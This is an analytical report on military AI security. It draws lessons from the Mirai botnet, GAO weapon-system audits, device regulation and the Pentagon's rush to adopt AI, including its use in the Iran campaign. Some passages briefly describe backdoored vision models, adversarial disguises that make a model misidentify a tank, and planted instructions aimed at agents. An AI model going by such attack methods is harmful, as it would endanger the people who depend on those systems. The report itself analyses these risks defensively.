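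A month later, attackers hit Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites by translating their names into numerical addresses. Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter became hard to reach, although nobody had attacked their own servers. The attackers probably didn't intend to disrupt these sites. Antonakakis and colleagues think the target was gaming, because several of the Dyn addresses attacked served Sony's PlayStation network and the same botnet was attacking other gaming services. Machines outside the Mirai botnet may also have taken part, because only 71 percent of the roughly 107,000 addresses the attack came from matched devices that the researchers had seen spreading Mirai.

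The Mirai botnet peaked at about 600,000 devices in late November, after the attack on Dyn. By then somebody had published its code, and new versions were exploiting a flaw in the remote-management software of home routers instead of guessing passwords. The flaw caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom, but the company repaired its customers' routers quickly because it could update them automatically. Several European networks that had suddenly joined the ten most infected had dropped back by 10 December.

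Most of the other devices had no such update service. Infections among them still fell, and by late February 2017 Mirai controlled only about 100,000 devices. Infections on Telefónica Colombia's network had dropped by 98.5 percent since September 2016, which suggests that some internet providers acted against the botnet from outside the devices. Someone who controls the network around an insecure device can therefore make it less dangerous without repairing it.

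### Smart devices on military bases

The Department of Defense and its staff own many of the same products. GAO looked at fitness trackers, phones, smart televisions and the controllers that run a base's electricity and water, but left out weapon systems and intelligence networks. It described scenarios the department had drawn up. In one, an insider and a poorly protected password let an enemy flood a dry dock and damage the ship inside. In another, a smart television picks up conversations.

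Those scenarios were hypothetical, but a 2015 assessment of an Army facility had found wireless devices that an adversary could use to break into the facility's industrial controls. No single office was responsible for securing such devices. The department's rules required it to survey every three years what an enemy could learn from its operations, but it wasn't doing so.

Officials told GAO they were particularly worried that the devices could reveal where troops were. In November 2017, a few months after the audit, the fitness company Strava published a world map of its users' exercise routes. In January 2018 an Australian student, Nathan Ruser, pointed out that it showed military bases. Few local people used the app in parts of Syria and Afghanistan, so the running routes of foreign soldiers stood out as bright lines on a dark background. That August, the department banned staff from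 using location tracking in operational areas.

The trackers worked as designed, and nobody had hacked them. Strava revealed the secret by combining millions of individually harmless records, much as a language model might reveal one by combining unclassified documents. A software update could have stopped further leaks, but it couldn't have deleted any copies of the map that people had already made.

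### Rules for devices came years later

The US, the UK and the EU all eventually made rules for connected devices, though they took different approaches.

| Rules | When they apply | Main requirement | Devices already sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| US procurement law | Ban since December 2022 | Federal agencies may not buy or use a device that keeps them from meeting federal security standards | Covered if an agency finds the problem when it reviews the contract |
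| UK product security rules | Since 29 April 2024 | No universal or easily guessed passwords, a way to report flaws, and a published minimum period for updates | Not covered |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Secure design, and handling of vulnerabilities while the product has support | Only the reporting duty, unless somebody substantially modifies the product |

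The American law uses the government's buying power. It covers even small purchases, and an agency needs a waiver to keep a device that doesn't meet the standards. Agencies have struggled to find out what they own. The White House budget office told 23 civilian agencies to list their devices by the end of September 2024. According to GAO's *Internet of Things* (2024), nine said they would miss the deadline, and later updates on the audit show that three still hadn't finished in spring 2026. Six agencies reported granting waivers, but five of those said they had reported them by mistake, and the budget office had not checked. By July 2026 no waivers were in force. This doesn't show that every device met the standards, because an agency without a complete list can't know whether its devices do.

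Britain regulates manufacturers and sellers instead. The government department DSIT, in *Cyber security of consumer IoT*, calls the British law the first of its kind in the world. The law has three modest technical requirements, which are set out in *Regulations* by OPSS, the office that enforces them. The password rule closes Mirai's original way in and costs manufacturers very little. Publishing an update period helps buyers compare products, though a manufacturer can still choose a short one. Yet a company that breaks the rules can be fined £10 million or 4 percent of its worldwide revenue, and can also face a recall, according to Cooley's *European Tech Regulation*. The rules cover only products "not previously available to UK consumers", according to *New security requirements for connected products in the UK* by the law firm Simmons & Simmons.

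The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further and covers software as well as hardware. It entered into force on 10 December 2024, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), but manufacturers got three years to prepare for most of it. The first duty to apply was to notify the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that this duty covers products already on the market. Another firm, Addleshaw Goddard, adds that manufacturers must keep reporting after they stop supporting a product, but no longer have to deal with its flaws. The authorities may therefore learn that criminals are using an old router whose flaws the manufacturer no longer has to fix.

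These rules would do little directly for military AI. The EU exempts products that companies develop or modify exclusively for defence, and the UK rules cover consumer goods. In the US, the budget office's policies under the 2020 law do not apply to national security systems, and an agency can waive the ban for national security reasons.

### The botnets kept growing

Botnets of insecure devices grew much larger in the decade after Mirai. Cloudflare, a company that filters attack traffic for its customers, estimated that the Aisuru botnet had between 1 and 4 million infected machines in the third quarter of 2025. In the fourth quarter, the company blocked an attack of 31.4 terabits per second, a record at the time, according to its *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report*. PC Gamer's *An unprecedented bombardment* (2026) links the attack to Aisuru and another botnet, Kimwolf. The attack was about 50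 times the size of the one on Krebs and roughly 30 times the size of the Mirai attacks that the hosting company OVH had reported, which exceeded 1 terabit per second according to Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*.

In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, which together had hijacked more than 3 million devices. Most were video recorders, web cameras and routers, the same kinds of product that Mirai had infected. The operators sold access to other criminals, and the botnets' targets included addresses on the Department of Defense's network, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). A military can therefore be attacked with insecure devices that it never bought.

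It is hard to tell how much the operation achieved. In its report on the first half of 2026, Cloudflare counted about 130 attacks above 1 terabit per second in the first quarter and 805 in the second, after the takedown. Part of the increase may have had little to do with hijacked devices, because attackers were turning to another method, tricking badly configured servers into sending large replies to the victim. The number fell to 251 in the third quarter, and Cloudflare (2026) suggests that the takedown may explain the fall. But that is still nearly twice the number from the first quarter, and new botnets have appeared. In August alone, ten years after the original Mirai program appeared, the company blocked 57 petabytes of traffic that it classified as Mirai, about a fifth of all the network-level attack traffic it blocked that quarter.

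Attackers also keep trying to exploit old flaws. Pogorelec (2026), in *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks*, reports that routers and cameras are still the main targets, and that one flaw attackers still try, in Linksys equipment, is 13 years old. Her figures come from a security company's records of attacks it blocked, so they don't show how often attacks succeed.

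This doesn't prove that the new rules failed, because the main European duties haven't started and no public count separates infected devices by year of sale. The rules also apply only in the places that adopted them. Brazil had more Mirai infections than any other country in September 2016, and it was the largest source of the attack traffic Cloudflare blocked in the first half of 2026, so a British password rule would address only a small part of the problem. Attackers have also found ways to infect devices that normally sit behind a firewall, where someone scanning the internet can't reach them directly, as Kimwolf and another of the four botnets did.

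Rules for new products work slowly because older devices stay in use. Suppose that devices last eight years and sales are steady. By December 2026, about 2.6 years after the British rules took effect, about a third of the devices in use would have been sold under them. In the EU, the share sold under its rules would reach half in December 2031, more than 15 years after Mirai appeared. If military equipment lasts 30 years, replacing half of it would take 15 years from the start of a new rule. Growing sales would raise these shares faster, but the old devices would remain, and an attacker can build a botnet from only some of them.

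### How well does the comparison fit military AI?

Buyers of military AI also have trouble judging how secure a product is, perhaps more than buyers of connected devices do. A specialist can often find a factory password by reading the manual or examining the device's software, but ordinary trials can miss a backdoor in a vision model. Unlike a shopper, an army can pay a red team to attack a product before buying it. That helps only if the contract gives the team enough access and the army is willing to act on the result.

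Military machine learning systems also resemble Internet of Things devices in sharing components. Attackers got into hundreds of thousands of devices with a short list of logins because a handful of manufacturers had supplied so many of them. Military projects share datasets, base models and small computers, so an attack that works on one supplier's equipment may also work on another's. Armed forces also often keep equipment much longer than households keep routers, and the supplier may lose interest or go out of business long before the equipment is retired.

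The economics of military systems are different, however. Owners of the hijacked cameras barely noticed the attack on Dyn, but an army suffers the consequences itself if its drones mistake tanks for trucks. It has a strong reason to care about security, even if the office that buys the drones isn't the unit that flies them. Millions of shoppers can't easily agree to boycott a camera, but a defence ministry is a single large customer that can write security requirements into a contract and refuse to pay for a product that doesn't meet them.

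The American procurement law shows some of the limits of that power. Years after Congress had told them not to use insecure devices, several large agencies still couldn't say which devices they owned. A ministry that can't list its models and the products that contain them would have the same trouble. Refusing a product is also difficult when only one supplier has what the ministry needs, or when a war makes delay dangerous.

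Hosted models are more like Deutsche Telekom's routers than the cameras Mirai infected, because one company could reach all the routers when it had a fix. Edge models on long-lived equipment that can't receive updates safely are much more like the cameras.

Damage from insecure devices was also far easier to see. Researchers could count Mirai's infections hour by hour because infected devices kept probing addresses across the internet. An enemy that finds a way to fool a targeting model may save it for a war, so the weakness could stay hidden much longer than it did in the cameras.

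The biggest difference is that early action could have protected connected devices more reliably than it can protect machine learning. Antonakakis and colleagues blame Mirai mainly on the absence of security practices that the computer industry had already developed in response to attacks on desktop machines. A different password for each camera would have stopped the original version, and manufacturers knew how to provide one. Nobody knows how to make a vision model reliable against every disguise, so the same early effort would give less certain protection. The history of connected devices is therefore good evidence for doing the known things first, such as encrypting a drone's storage, providing a safe way to update it and keeping a list of the models in use. Encryption with a well-protected key, for example, could have kept the target list on the Russian drone secret. That history is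 weaker evidence for holding back a system until researchers solve a problem that may have no complete solution.

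## What happened to weapon systems built before their software was secured?

The US Department of Defense spent decades building software into its weapons before it paid much attention to securing it. Those weapons are a closer comparison for military machine learning than home cameras are, because the department buys both weapons and machine learning, and its own forces suffer when either fails. The fullest public account is GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), published when the department planned to spend about $1.66 trillion on its major weapons.

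GAO reviewed reports by the military's own test teams, who had tried to break into selected weapons between 2012 and 2017, but did not attack any weapons itself. Its staff also interviewed officials from nine major weapon programmes, the test organisations, the National Security Agency (NSA) and several research institutes.

### What the test teams found

Nearly every major weapon that went through operational testing in those years had a vulnerability serious enough to threaten its mission. In one test, two people got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control within a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals and could watch their screens and manipulate the system. A third team displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue.

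Most of this took little skill. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several weapons contained commercial or open-source software that still had its default password, which the testers looked up online. One weapon restricted each user to the functions they needed, but its parts exchanged messages without encryption, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and log in with it. Just scanning some systems shut down parts of them, and one team had to stop for safety reasons.

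The nine seconds it took to guess the password are less significant than they seem. A test official told GAO that an enemy can spend months or years attacking one weapon, so it hardly matters whether guessing a password takes a few hours or a few days.

Operators often did not know they were under attack. Nobody noticed one team for several weeks, or another that was deliberately "noisy". When a team rebooted a system to imitate an attack on its availability, the operators suspected nothing because the system often crashed for no clear reason. Another weapon's alarm correctly detected the intruders, but it was always red, so people had stopped looking at it.

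Not every weapon did so badly. One kept out remote attackers, though not people with physical access to it.

The test teams also found old flaws that programmes had never repaired. In one case, only 1 of 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment had been fixed. Officials said they had identified a solution but that, for some reason, nobody had implemented it, and they blamed the contractor. Another team exploited 10 vulnerabilities that earlier testers had reported.

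Many of the programme officials GAO met nevertheless believed their systems were secure, including some whose systems nobody had tested. They pointed to lists of the protections they had installed. Others called the tests unrealistic because the testers received more information and access than an enemy would have. NSA officials and the test organisations disagreed, saying that a foreign intelligence service has far more time and money than a test team and that the extra access partly makes up for the difference. Their argument is convincing in general, but nobody outside the department can judge whether a particular test was fair, because the details are secret.

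### How far the audit can be trusted

GAO chose the nine programmes for variety, so they aren't a statistical sample of all weapons. It did not name them, and it left some examples deliberately vague. Readers can't tell what share of all weapons two people could take over in a day, or whether ships are safer than aircraft. The weapons were still in development when the teams tested them. Engineers may have fixed some flaws before troops received them, but the case of the 20 vulnerabilities is a reason not to assume so.

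Other limits on the tests would have made the weapons look safer than they were. Most tests lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. Teams looked for the easiest way in and didn't try to list every flaw. They mostly imitated attackers of low or moderate skill, and generally didn't test industrial controls, such as those that run a ship's engines. One weapon relied on its contractor's corporate network, which the testers weren't allowed to attack. GAO concluded that the department probably knew about only a fraction of its vulnerabilities.

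### Why nobody secured them earlier

The department had plenty of warning. In 1991 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, wrote that society was becoming more vulnerable to attacks on computers as they spread into physical machinery. In 1996 GAO reported that attackers had seized control of entire defence systems. The Defense Science Board, which advises the department, warned in 2007 about the department's growing dependence on software of uneven quality, and in 2013 it listed weapons among the possible targets. Officials and experts told GAO that the department put little emphasis on security when buying weapons until around 2014. It had concentrated on its networks and on office systems such as accounting.

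Software had meanwhile taken over nearly every function of a weapon, from an aircraft's oxygen supply to the interception of missiles. There were good reasons for this, such as the Navy's wish for ships that needed smaller crews. A weapon with no direct connection to the internet can still take in data through a radio or radar receiver, a USB stick or another system that is connected. Some officials nevertheless thought their weapons were safe because they had no direct connection.

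The department's process for buying weapons led programmes to neglect security. Early in a programme, officials set the weapon's most important requirements, such as how far it must fly. These requirements shape the design, and reviewers later measure the programme against them. For years the department's rules did not say that these requirements had to include resistance to cyberattack, so many weapons began with no high-level security requirement. Their programme offices then tried to avoid security tests, arguing that nobody should judge them against a requirement they didn't have.

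There were also too few people who could do the work. Securing a weapon takes knowledge of computer security, the department's buying process, and the particular radar or aircraft. Test officials said their staff tended to leave for better-paid private jobs once they had gained experience. According to a 2014 RAND study that GAO cites, the best specialists could earn more than $200,000 to $250,000 a year, far above the department's pay scale.

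Secrecy made the shortage worse. The department typically classifies vulnerabilities in fielded weapons as top secret or higher, since a list of flaws would be very useful to an enemy. But the officials who assessed weapons for vulnerabilities were not allowed to tell other programmes what they had found, so a designer could repeat a mistake that colleagues elsewhere had already discovered.

### What late security cost

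GAO states the central claim of the argument for early security, that "bolting on" security late in development or after deployment is harder and more expensive than designing it in. It gives no figure and does not compare weapons secured early with weapons secured late, so the claim is an expert judgement and not a measurement.

The audit also explains why a retrofit takes so long. Officials from one programme were supposed to install software patches within 21 days of release, but fully testing a patch on their system could take months. They had good reason to be careful, because a faulty patch is more dangerous in an aircraft, where it could kill the crew, than in an email system. Some weapons can receive a tested patch only when they return to particular places, so they may operate for long periods with known flaws.

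Old weapons can also endanger new ones. If a well-protected aircraft exchanges data with an older, poorly protected system, an attacker may be able to reach the aircraft through that system. Replacing half of a connected fleet with secure equipment may therefore provide much less than half the protection of replacing all of it. Many officials expected the late start to have lasting effects, and GAO thought the department probably had "an entire generation" of weapons designed without adequate attention to security.

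Two years later, Doubleday (2020), in *GAO: Pentagon neglects cybersecurity in weapons programs*, reported on an audit in which some programmes could face higher costs and delays after neglecting software and security early on. This evidence on cost is more relevant because it concerns actual programmes. But it combines general software problems with security problems, so it doesn't show how much of the expense came from securing the weapons late.

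### The repair effort since 2018

Even before the audit, the department had begun to change. From 2014 it issued or revised at least 15 policies and guides, which for the first time applied its security rules explicitly to weapons. Congress had told it to assess the vulnerabilities of every weapon system by the end of 2019. Representative Jim Langevin, a member of the House Armed Services Committee, welcomed the progress but said the department "has not moved fast enough", according to CyberScoop's *GAO report shows how easy it is to hack DOD weapon systems*.

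Security testing was the first thing to improve. GAO's follow-up report, *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021), found that the programmes it examined had carried out or planned more security tests during development than earlier programmes, and had better access to experts. A Defense Department instruction from November 2020 requires repeated security testing in weapon programmes, beginning with a study of what security the weapon needs and ending with a simulated attack on a unit trained to use it.

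Contracts improved much more slowly. The department's guidance warned that "if it is not in the contract, do not expect to get it". Yet three of the five programmes whose contracts GAO reviewed included no cybersecurity requirements when they awarded them. Some added vague requirements later. A contractor has to deliver only what the contract specifies, so a programme that wants more after signing has to negotiate the change and probably pay for it.

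Only the Air Force had service-wide instructions on how to write security into a contract. In March 2021, GAO recommended that the other services produce their own, which required no new technology. The Army did so a year later. In May 2026 the Navy, which also answers for the Marine Corps, said it expected to finish by the end of fiscal year 2028, about seven and a half years after the recommendation.

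Some programmes still plan their security tests late. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 programmes with a combined cost of more than $2.4 trillion. Two of them will fit new engines and a new radar to the B-52, a 1950s bomber design that the Air Force intends to fly through the 2050s. Each of the two plans to hold two key security tests after production has started, although the department's guidance recommended doing so during development. GAO notes that late testing leaves too little time and money to correct vulnerabilities before deployment.

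The programmes' officials say the existing engines and radar urgently need replacing, and the engine programme describes its plan as a balance between risk and urgency. That may well be the right decision for an ageing bomber. The department made the same choice for earlier weapons, but two programmes out of 104 are too few to show how common that choice is.

New rules take years to affect the weapons troops use. The average programme in the 2026 assessment needs more than 12 years to deliver a first usable capability, so a weapon begun under improved rules in 2018 would arrive around 2030. The department has also made deep cuts to its independent weapons testing office, and the number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

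Some of the department's office systems have security gaps too. GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) examined 24 business computing programmes and found that two had no strategy for reducing cyber threats. Bernstein (2026) reports in *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology* that defence leaders were still working to secure old hardware in December 2026, eight years after the original audit.

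Testing has increased and the rules have improved, though the paperwork is slow, but none of this shows whether a two-person team would now need longer than a day to take over a weapon. The best evidence would be a repeat of the 2012 to 2017 comparison, with a count of the serious flaws still unfixed in fielded weapons, but the department's secrecy rules would probably keep that count from the public.

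### The "tenfold" warning

On 10 September 2026, Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the defence of the department's networks, told a conference in Washington that the military had put off maintaining them for three decades "to our potential peril". He wanted troops to treat a network as they treat a tank, and to install patches and upgrades as soon as they come out.

Stanton also mentioned a tenfold increase, which news outlets have reported in two ways. *Top cyber general warns of Pentagon 'peril' as tech vulnerability spikes* (Raw Story, 2026), based on a *Washington Post* article, describes a tenfold rise in vulnerabilities across the department's own networks. *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'* (2026), the report from the conference itself, says he told the audience that the number of zero-day vulnerabilities had grown "by a factor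 of ten". Attackers can use these vulnerabilities before the people responsible for the software know about them or have a fix. On this account, he was describing the threat to software in general and had not counted the flaws in military networks.

He gave no starting date or source for the figure. Many of the flaws have probably been in the software for years, and AI has made them easier to find, so the increase in discoveries doesn't mean that programmers are making ten times as many mistakes. The owner of an old weapon is still at greater risk, because a flaw that was harmless while nobody knew about it becomes dangerous once an enemy learns of it.

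### AI finds old flaws faster

AI also makes small flaws more dangerous. Security teams used to concentrate on critical vulnerabilities and leave minor ones for later. But an attacker can sometimes combine several minor flaws, for example by using one to read a file, a second to turn the file's contents into a login, and a third to gain administrator privileges. GAO described this technique in 2018, but using it took a lot of skill and patience. A system with 20 minor flaws has 6,840 possible sequences of three (20 × 19 × 18). Nearly all lead nowhere, but an AI agent can keep trying them long after a person would have given up. Stanton told the conference that attackers can now join "seemingly insignificant" flaws in this way.

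Defenders can use the same tools. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that defenders use AI to find vulnerabilities in source code, the human-readable form of a program, and to search large amounts of network data. If the department has a weapon's source code, it ought to have an advantage, because it can examine the code before an enemy sees it. But contractors own parts of some weapons, and officials told the 2018 auditors that programme offices might not know which industrial controls their weapons contained.

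Many attacks still rely on basic weaknesses rather than clever discoveries. GAO reported that in February 2026 a low-skilled attacker used commercial AI services and stolen passwords to break into devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. The military's testers had been finding these kinds of weakness since 2012.

### AI can also rewrite old software

AI can also now rewrite a big program in another programming language in days, which makes some large repairs much faster. Some newer languages, such as Rust, block many of the memory errors that attackers exploit, so rewriting a program in one of them can remove a whole class of flaws without anyone finding each one.

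This weakens the argument for designing security into ordinary software from the start, which was partly that rewriting a large program later cost too much. If an old weapon's software is available and engineers have good tests for it, they may now be able to replace the code instead of patching it for another 30 years.

The saving is smaller for a weapon than for an office program because writing the code is only part of a military repair. In a hypothetical case, engineers need 4 weeks to write a correction and 12 weeks to test it, and the average aircraft then takes 20 weeks to return to a base that can install the correction.

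| Stage | Without AI | AI speeds up the writing | AI also halves the testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the correction | 4 weeks | 1 week | 1 week |
| Test it | 12 weeks | 12 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Wait for the aircraft | 20 weeks | 20 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Total | 36 weeks | 33 weeks | 27 weeks |

Writing the correction four times as fast shortens the whole repair by only 8 percent. An enemy who uses AI to find the flaw does not have to wait for testing and installation. Engineers can test and install many corrections together, so ten times as many flaws need not require ten times as many trials, but the weapon stays exposed until the batch is ready.

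Stanton also said he would not allow an AI agent on his network unless its operators understood what it was doing, because a change it made to the settings could cut off the radio of an infantryman under fire. He suggested testing changes first on a digital twin, a virtual copy of the real system. GAO found in 2026 that few weapon programmes were developing digital twins that met its standards, and neither of the B-52 programmes had one.

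A rewrite also keeps bad design decisions. If the weapon's original software has a default password and sends messages unencrypted, a faithful translation will too. Engineers have to decide to fix these flaws, and they could have done so without AI.

### Why a rewrite doesn't repair a trained model

Suppose an AI agent translates all the code that runs a drone's vision model into Rust overnight. The new program loads the same parameters and does the same arithmetic with them, so if a printed sheet on a tank's roof made the old program identify the tank as a truck, the new one will make the same mistake.

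A translation of ordinary software succeeds if the new program behaves like the old one in normal use. The translation can remove memory errors without changing that behavior, because the errors are accidents in how the code does its job. In a trained model, the same parameters produce both the right answers and the wrong answer about the tank, so a translation that preserves the right answers also preserves the wrong one.

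Engineers have to retrain the model instead, which changes its parameters. AI can help by inventing disguises, producing pictures of them and running the tests. But although engineers can check rewritten code against the original or a specification, no specification lists the correct answer for every picture a drone might take. Engineers can test a retrained model only on a sample of pictures, and attackers can use AI to search for weak spots outside that sample.

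The rest of the system is easier to improve. An AI agent can rewrite the program that loads the model, encrypt the drone's storage or add a check on the model's output, since these are all changes to ordinary code. AI may therefore make it much cheaper to retrofit the software around a model while doing little to fix the weakness in the model itself.

### What carries over to machine learning

The weapon record is strongest as evidence of how the department handles security. The same department contracts for machine learning systems, under much the same secrecy rules and pressure to deliver. It took more than 20 years to act on the first warnings about weapons, tested them against requirements that didn't mention security, and left 19 of 20 known flaws in one weapon even though officials had a solution. An official who promises to secure a model after it is in service is relying on a process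 that has often failed to finish much easier repairs.

The flaws in weapon software and in machine learning models are less alike. Engineers already knew how to stop the attacks that worked on these weapons, as they did with home cameras, but nobody knows how to protect a vision model against every disguise. Early spending on the model itself is therefore less worthwhile than it would have been for weapon software, though models are also harder to fix later.

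GAO's work shows that late repair was slow, but it does not estimate what the US would have lost by keeping ships and aircraft out of service until they were secure. Nor does the 2018 audit describe an enemy defeating one of these weapons in battle through its software. An official could reasonably reply that the department got decades of use from insecure weapons and that the risk was worth taking, at least against the opponents it fought. The weapons would face a harder test in a war with a country that has a capable cyber force.

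Planted errors were already hard to tell from ordinary ones before machine learning, as when the operators mistook an attack for another crash.

The old weaknesses also affect the new systems directly, because models run on the department's existing networks and increasingly inside its existing weapons. An attacker who controls an operator's terminal can remove the yellow box from around a truck without knowing anything about the model that drew it. Spending money to make a model harder to fool achieves little while an enemy can take over the terminal with a default password.

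## Why do armed forces adopt machine learning before it is secure?

The Department of Defense fielded insecure weapons for decades because it gave their security little priority. With machine learning, it has openly put speed first. In the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), a memorandum signed on 9 January, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told the armed forces to become "AI-first" and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

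Alignment usually means how closely a model does what its developers or users intend, and Hegseth doesn't define it. It isn't the same as security, because a vision model can do what its developers wanted on every ordinary picture and still fail on one that an enemy has designed. But several of his instructions affect security directly:

- The department's AI office must arrange for vendors' latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release. Meeting this schedule is a main criterion for buying models in future.
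- Officials must eliminate "blockers". These include authorizations to operate, which are official decisions that a system's security risk is acceptable, and test and evaluation, the formal trials of whether a system works and survives attack.
- A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute.
- Anyone who refuses the AI office's request for data must justify the refusal within seven days.

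In a speech at SpaceX the same month, Hegseth said the department now treated barriers such as testing as "operational risks", according to Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Security specialists would more often use that phrase for an untested system.

None of this abolishes testing. The board can't waive a law, and the memorandum's classified annexes may contain security instructions. One public instruction could even make later repair easier. It requires programme managers to insist on documented connections between a system's parts, so that another company can replace a component without the main contractor's help.

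### How far adoption has gone

When the second Trump administration took office in January 2025, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI. In December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial language models. More than 1.3 million people had used it by 1 May 2026, according to the department's announcement *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*. In September Mazol said that 1.7 million out of 3 million had used it, and that about half a million used generative AI nearly every day (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*).

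That same week, the department's AI chief said GenAI.mil had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The two figures can't both be right if they count the same people at the same time. Mazol may have been using an older total, because the 1.7 million figure had been published two weeks earlier. Neither figure measures how useful the tools are, and Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use*, writes that the quality of the work is still unproven.

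The number of agents may matter more for security than the number of users. A senior official said in April that staff had created 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil, and the May announcement refers to "hundreds of thousands". Many probably do simple office tasks. But any agent that reads material from outside the department and can act on it gives an attacker another system to target with planted instructions.

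Michael Aaron Cody, in *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026), worries more about the people using the chatbots. He cites research finding that users often tell a chatbot more than they would tell another person or write on a questionnaire. He also notes that fans of the video game *War Thunder* have repeatedly posted restricted military documents online to win arguments about weapons. He argues that if millions of people use a chatbot at work every day, some will become careless about what they put into it. He doesn't claim that this has already led to a catastrophic breach.

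On 1 May the department also went from one approved vendor of advanced AI on its most highly classified networks to eight, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). Some of the eight mainly provide infrastructure, and some were still negotiating their contracts when the department announced them, according to *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (Breaking Defense, 2026). The extra suppliers reduce the dependence that the dispute over Claude exposed, but they also give the department more models to test.

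New models have arrived more slowly than the memorandum requires. Hegseth said in January that xAI's model Grok would join GenAI.mil later that month, but it arrived on 31 August, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. ChatGPT joined the same day after months of security testing, as Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, so the department did not skip every check to meet a deadline. The seven-month wait was still short by past standards. Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its cloud for top-secret work, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026), although the rules for top-secret networks are stricter than those for GenAI.mil's unclassified network.

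### Language models in the Iran campaign

The US began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026 and hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to US Central Command figures in Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). After 38 days the total was 13,000. Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, said the military had used Maven Smart System throughout the campaign. Classified use of the system rose by 89 percent in a month during the campaign, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*. At the peak, its language models processed about 20 billion tokens of text a day, 45 times the earlier level.

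These figures don't show how many targets a language model helped choose, and published accounts differ on what the models did. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a *Washington Post* report that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an add-on that helped the other parts of Maven work together and did not directly recommend targets. Both accounts could be true if the *Post* was describing Maven as a whole.

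In a court statement, Stanley also credited Grok with helping US forces use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in the first four days, according to Air Force Times' *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026). But he didn't explain how operators had used it. The government filed the statement to defend a power plant that supplies xAI's data centres, so it had a reason to stress how much the military needed Grok.

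The campaign better shows how much the military depended on these models. Hours before the strikes, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude because of the contract dispute, but Central Command used it anyway. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, writes that removing Claude from the department's systems would take months. The military planned to keep using it until a replacement was ready, according to The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). Commanders would have had the same trouble obeying the order if a newly discovered security flaw had prompted it. This supports the early-security argument's claim that dependence makes later repair harder, even for a hosted model.

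On the first day of the war on Iran, a US missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a neighbouring military base, and US intelligence had not recorded the change, although the school had been fenced off by 2016. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that officials told the *New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. There is also no sign that an enemy tampered with the records. But the wrong entry got through every check before the strike, and one planted by an enemy might have too.

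Klare also writes that, after a strike, the system can review damage reports and produce a new list of targets within minutes. If an enemy could make an intact missile launcher look destroyed, the system might leave it off the next list.

### The case for speed

Graham reports that Stanley, when asked about calls to slow AI development, answered that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". He worries that a country that stops to secure its systems may have to fight one that didn't. The harm from delay is also more immediate than the harm from insecurity. Soldiers who need a tool this year may die without it, whereas an attack on the tool might never happen.

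Commanders say speed protected their own forces in Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said AI tools helped leaders make decisions "faster than the enemy can react". Klare writes that US officials valued selecting new targets quickly because it kept Iran from rebuilding what it had lost. More than 1,500 of the targets were air defences, and destroying a missile battery early keeps it from firing at pilots later. Nobody outside the government can calculate how many lives the speed saved, or how much of it came from machine learning.

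The department also has a history of being slow. FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) argues that its usual failure "is not invention; it is adoption". A trial succeeds in one unit but spreads no further because nobody can get the data or approval. On this view, Hegseth's deadlines are a remedy for a bureaucracy that will otherwise wait for years. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* gives the example of drafting contracts, which AI can do in hours instead of weeks. It would make no sense to delay such a tool for a long study of camouflage patterns. The piece also says that the department already has human oversight and other guardrails against the worst risks.

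Another argument for speed is that developers can learn things from a system's use that they can't learn from tests. Hegseth wants "feedback within days not years". No test range reproduces all the roads, weather and operator fatigue that a system will encounter in service. Project Maven went from training its first models to live operations in under a year, according to Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline*, and its developers could then use experience from real missions to improve the models.

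Adopting models quickly can even improve security, because newer models may resist attack much better, as Google's did in tests by Kurakin and colleagues. A slow approval process can leave troops exposed by keeping them on the older version. Hegseth makes a similar point when he writes that models are becoming "more robust every day".

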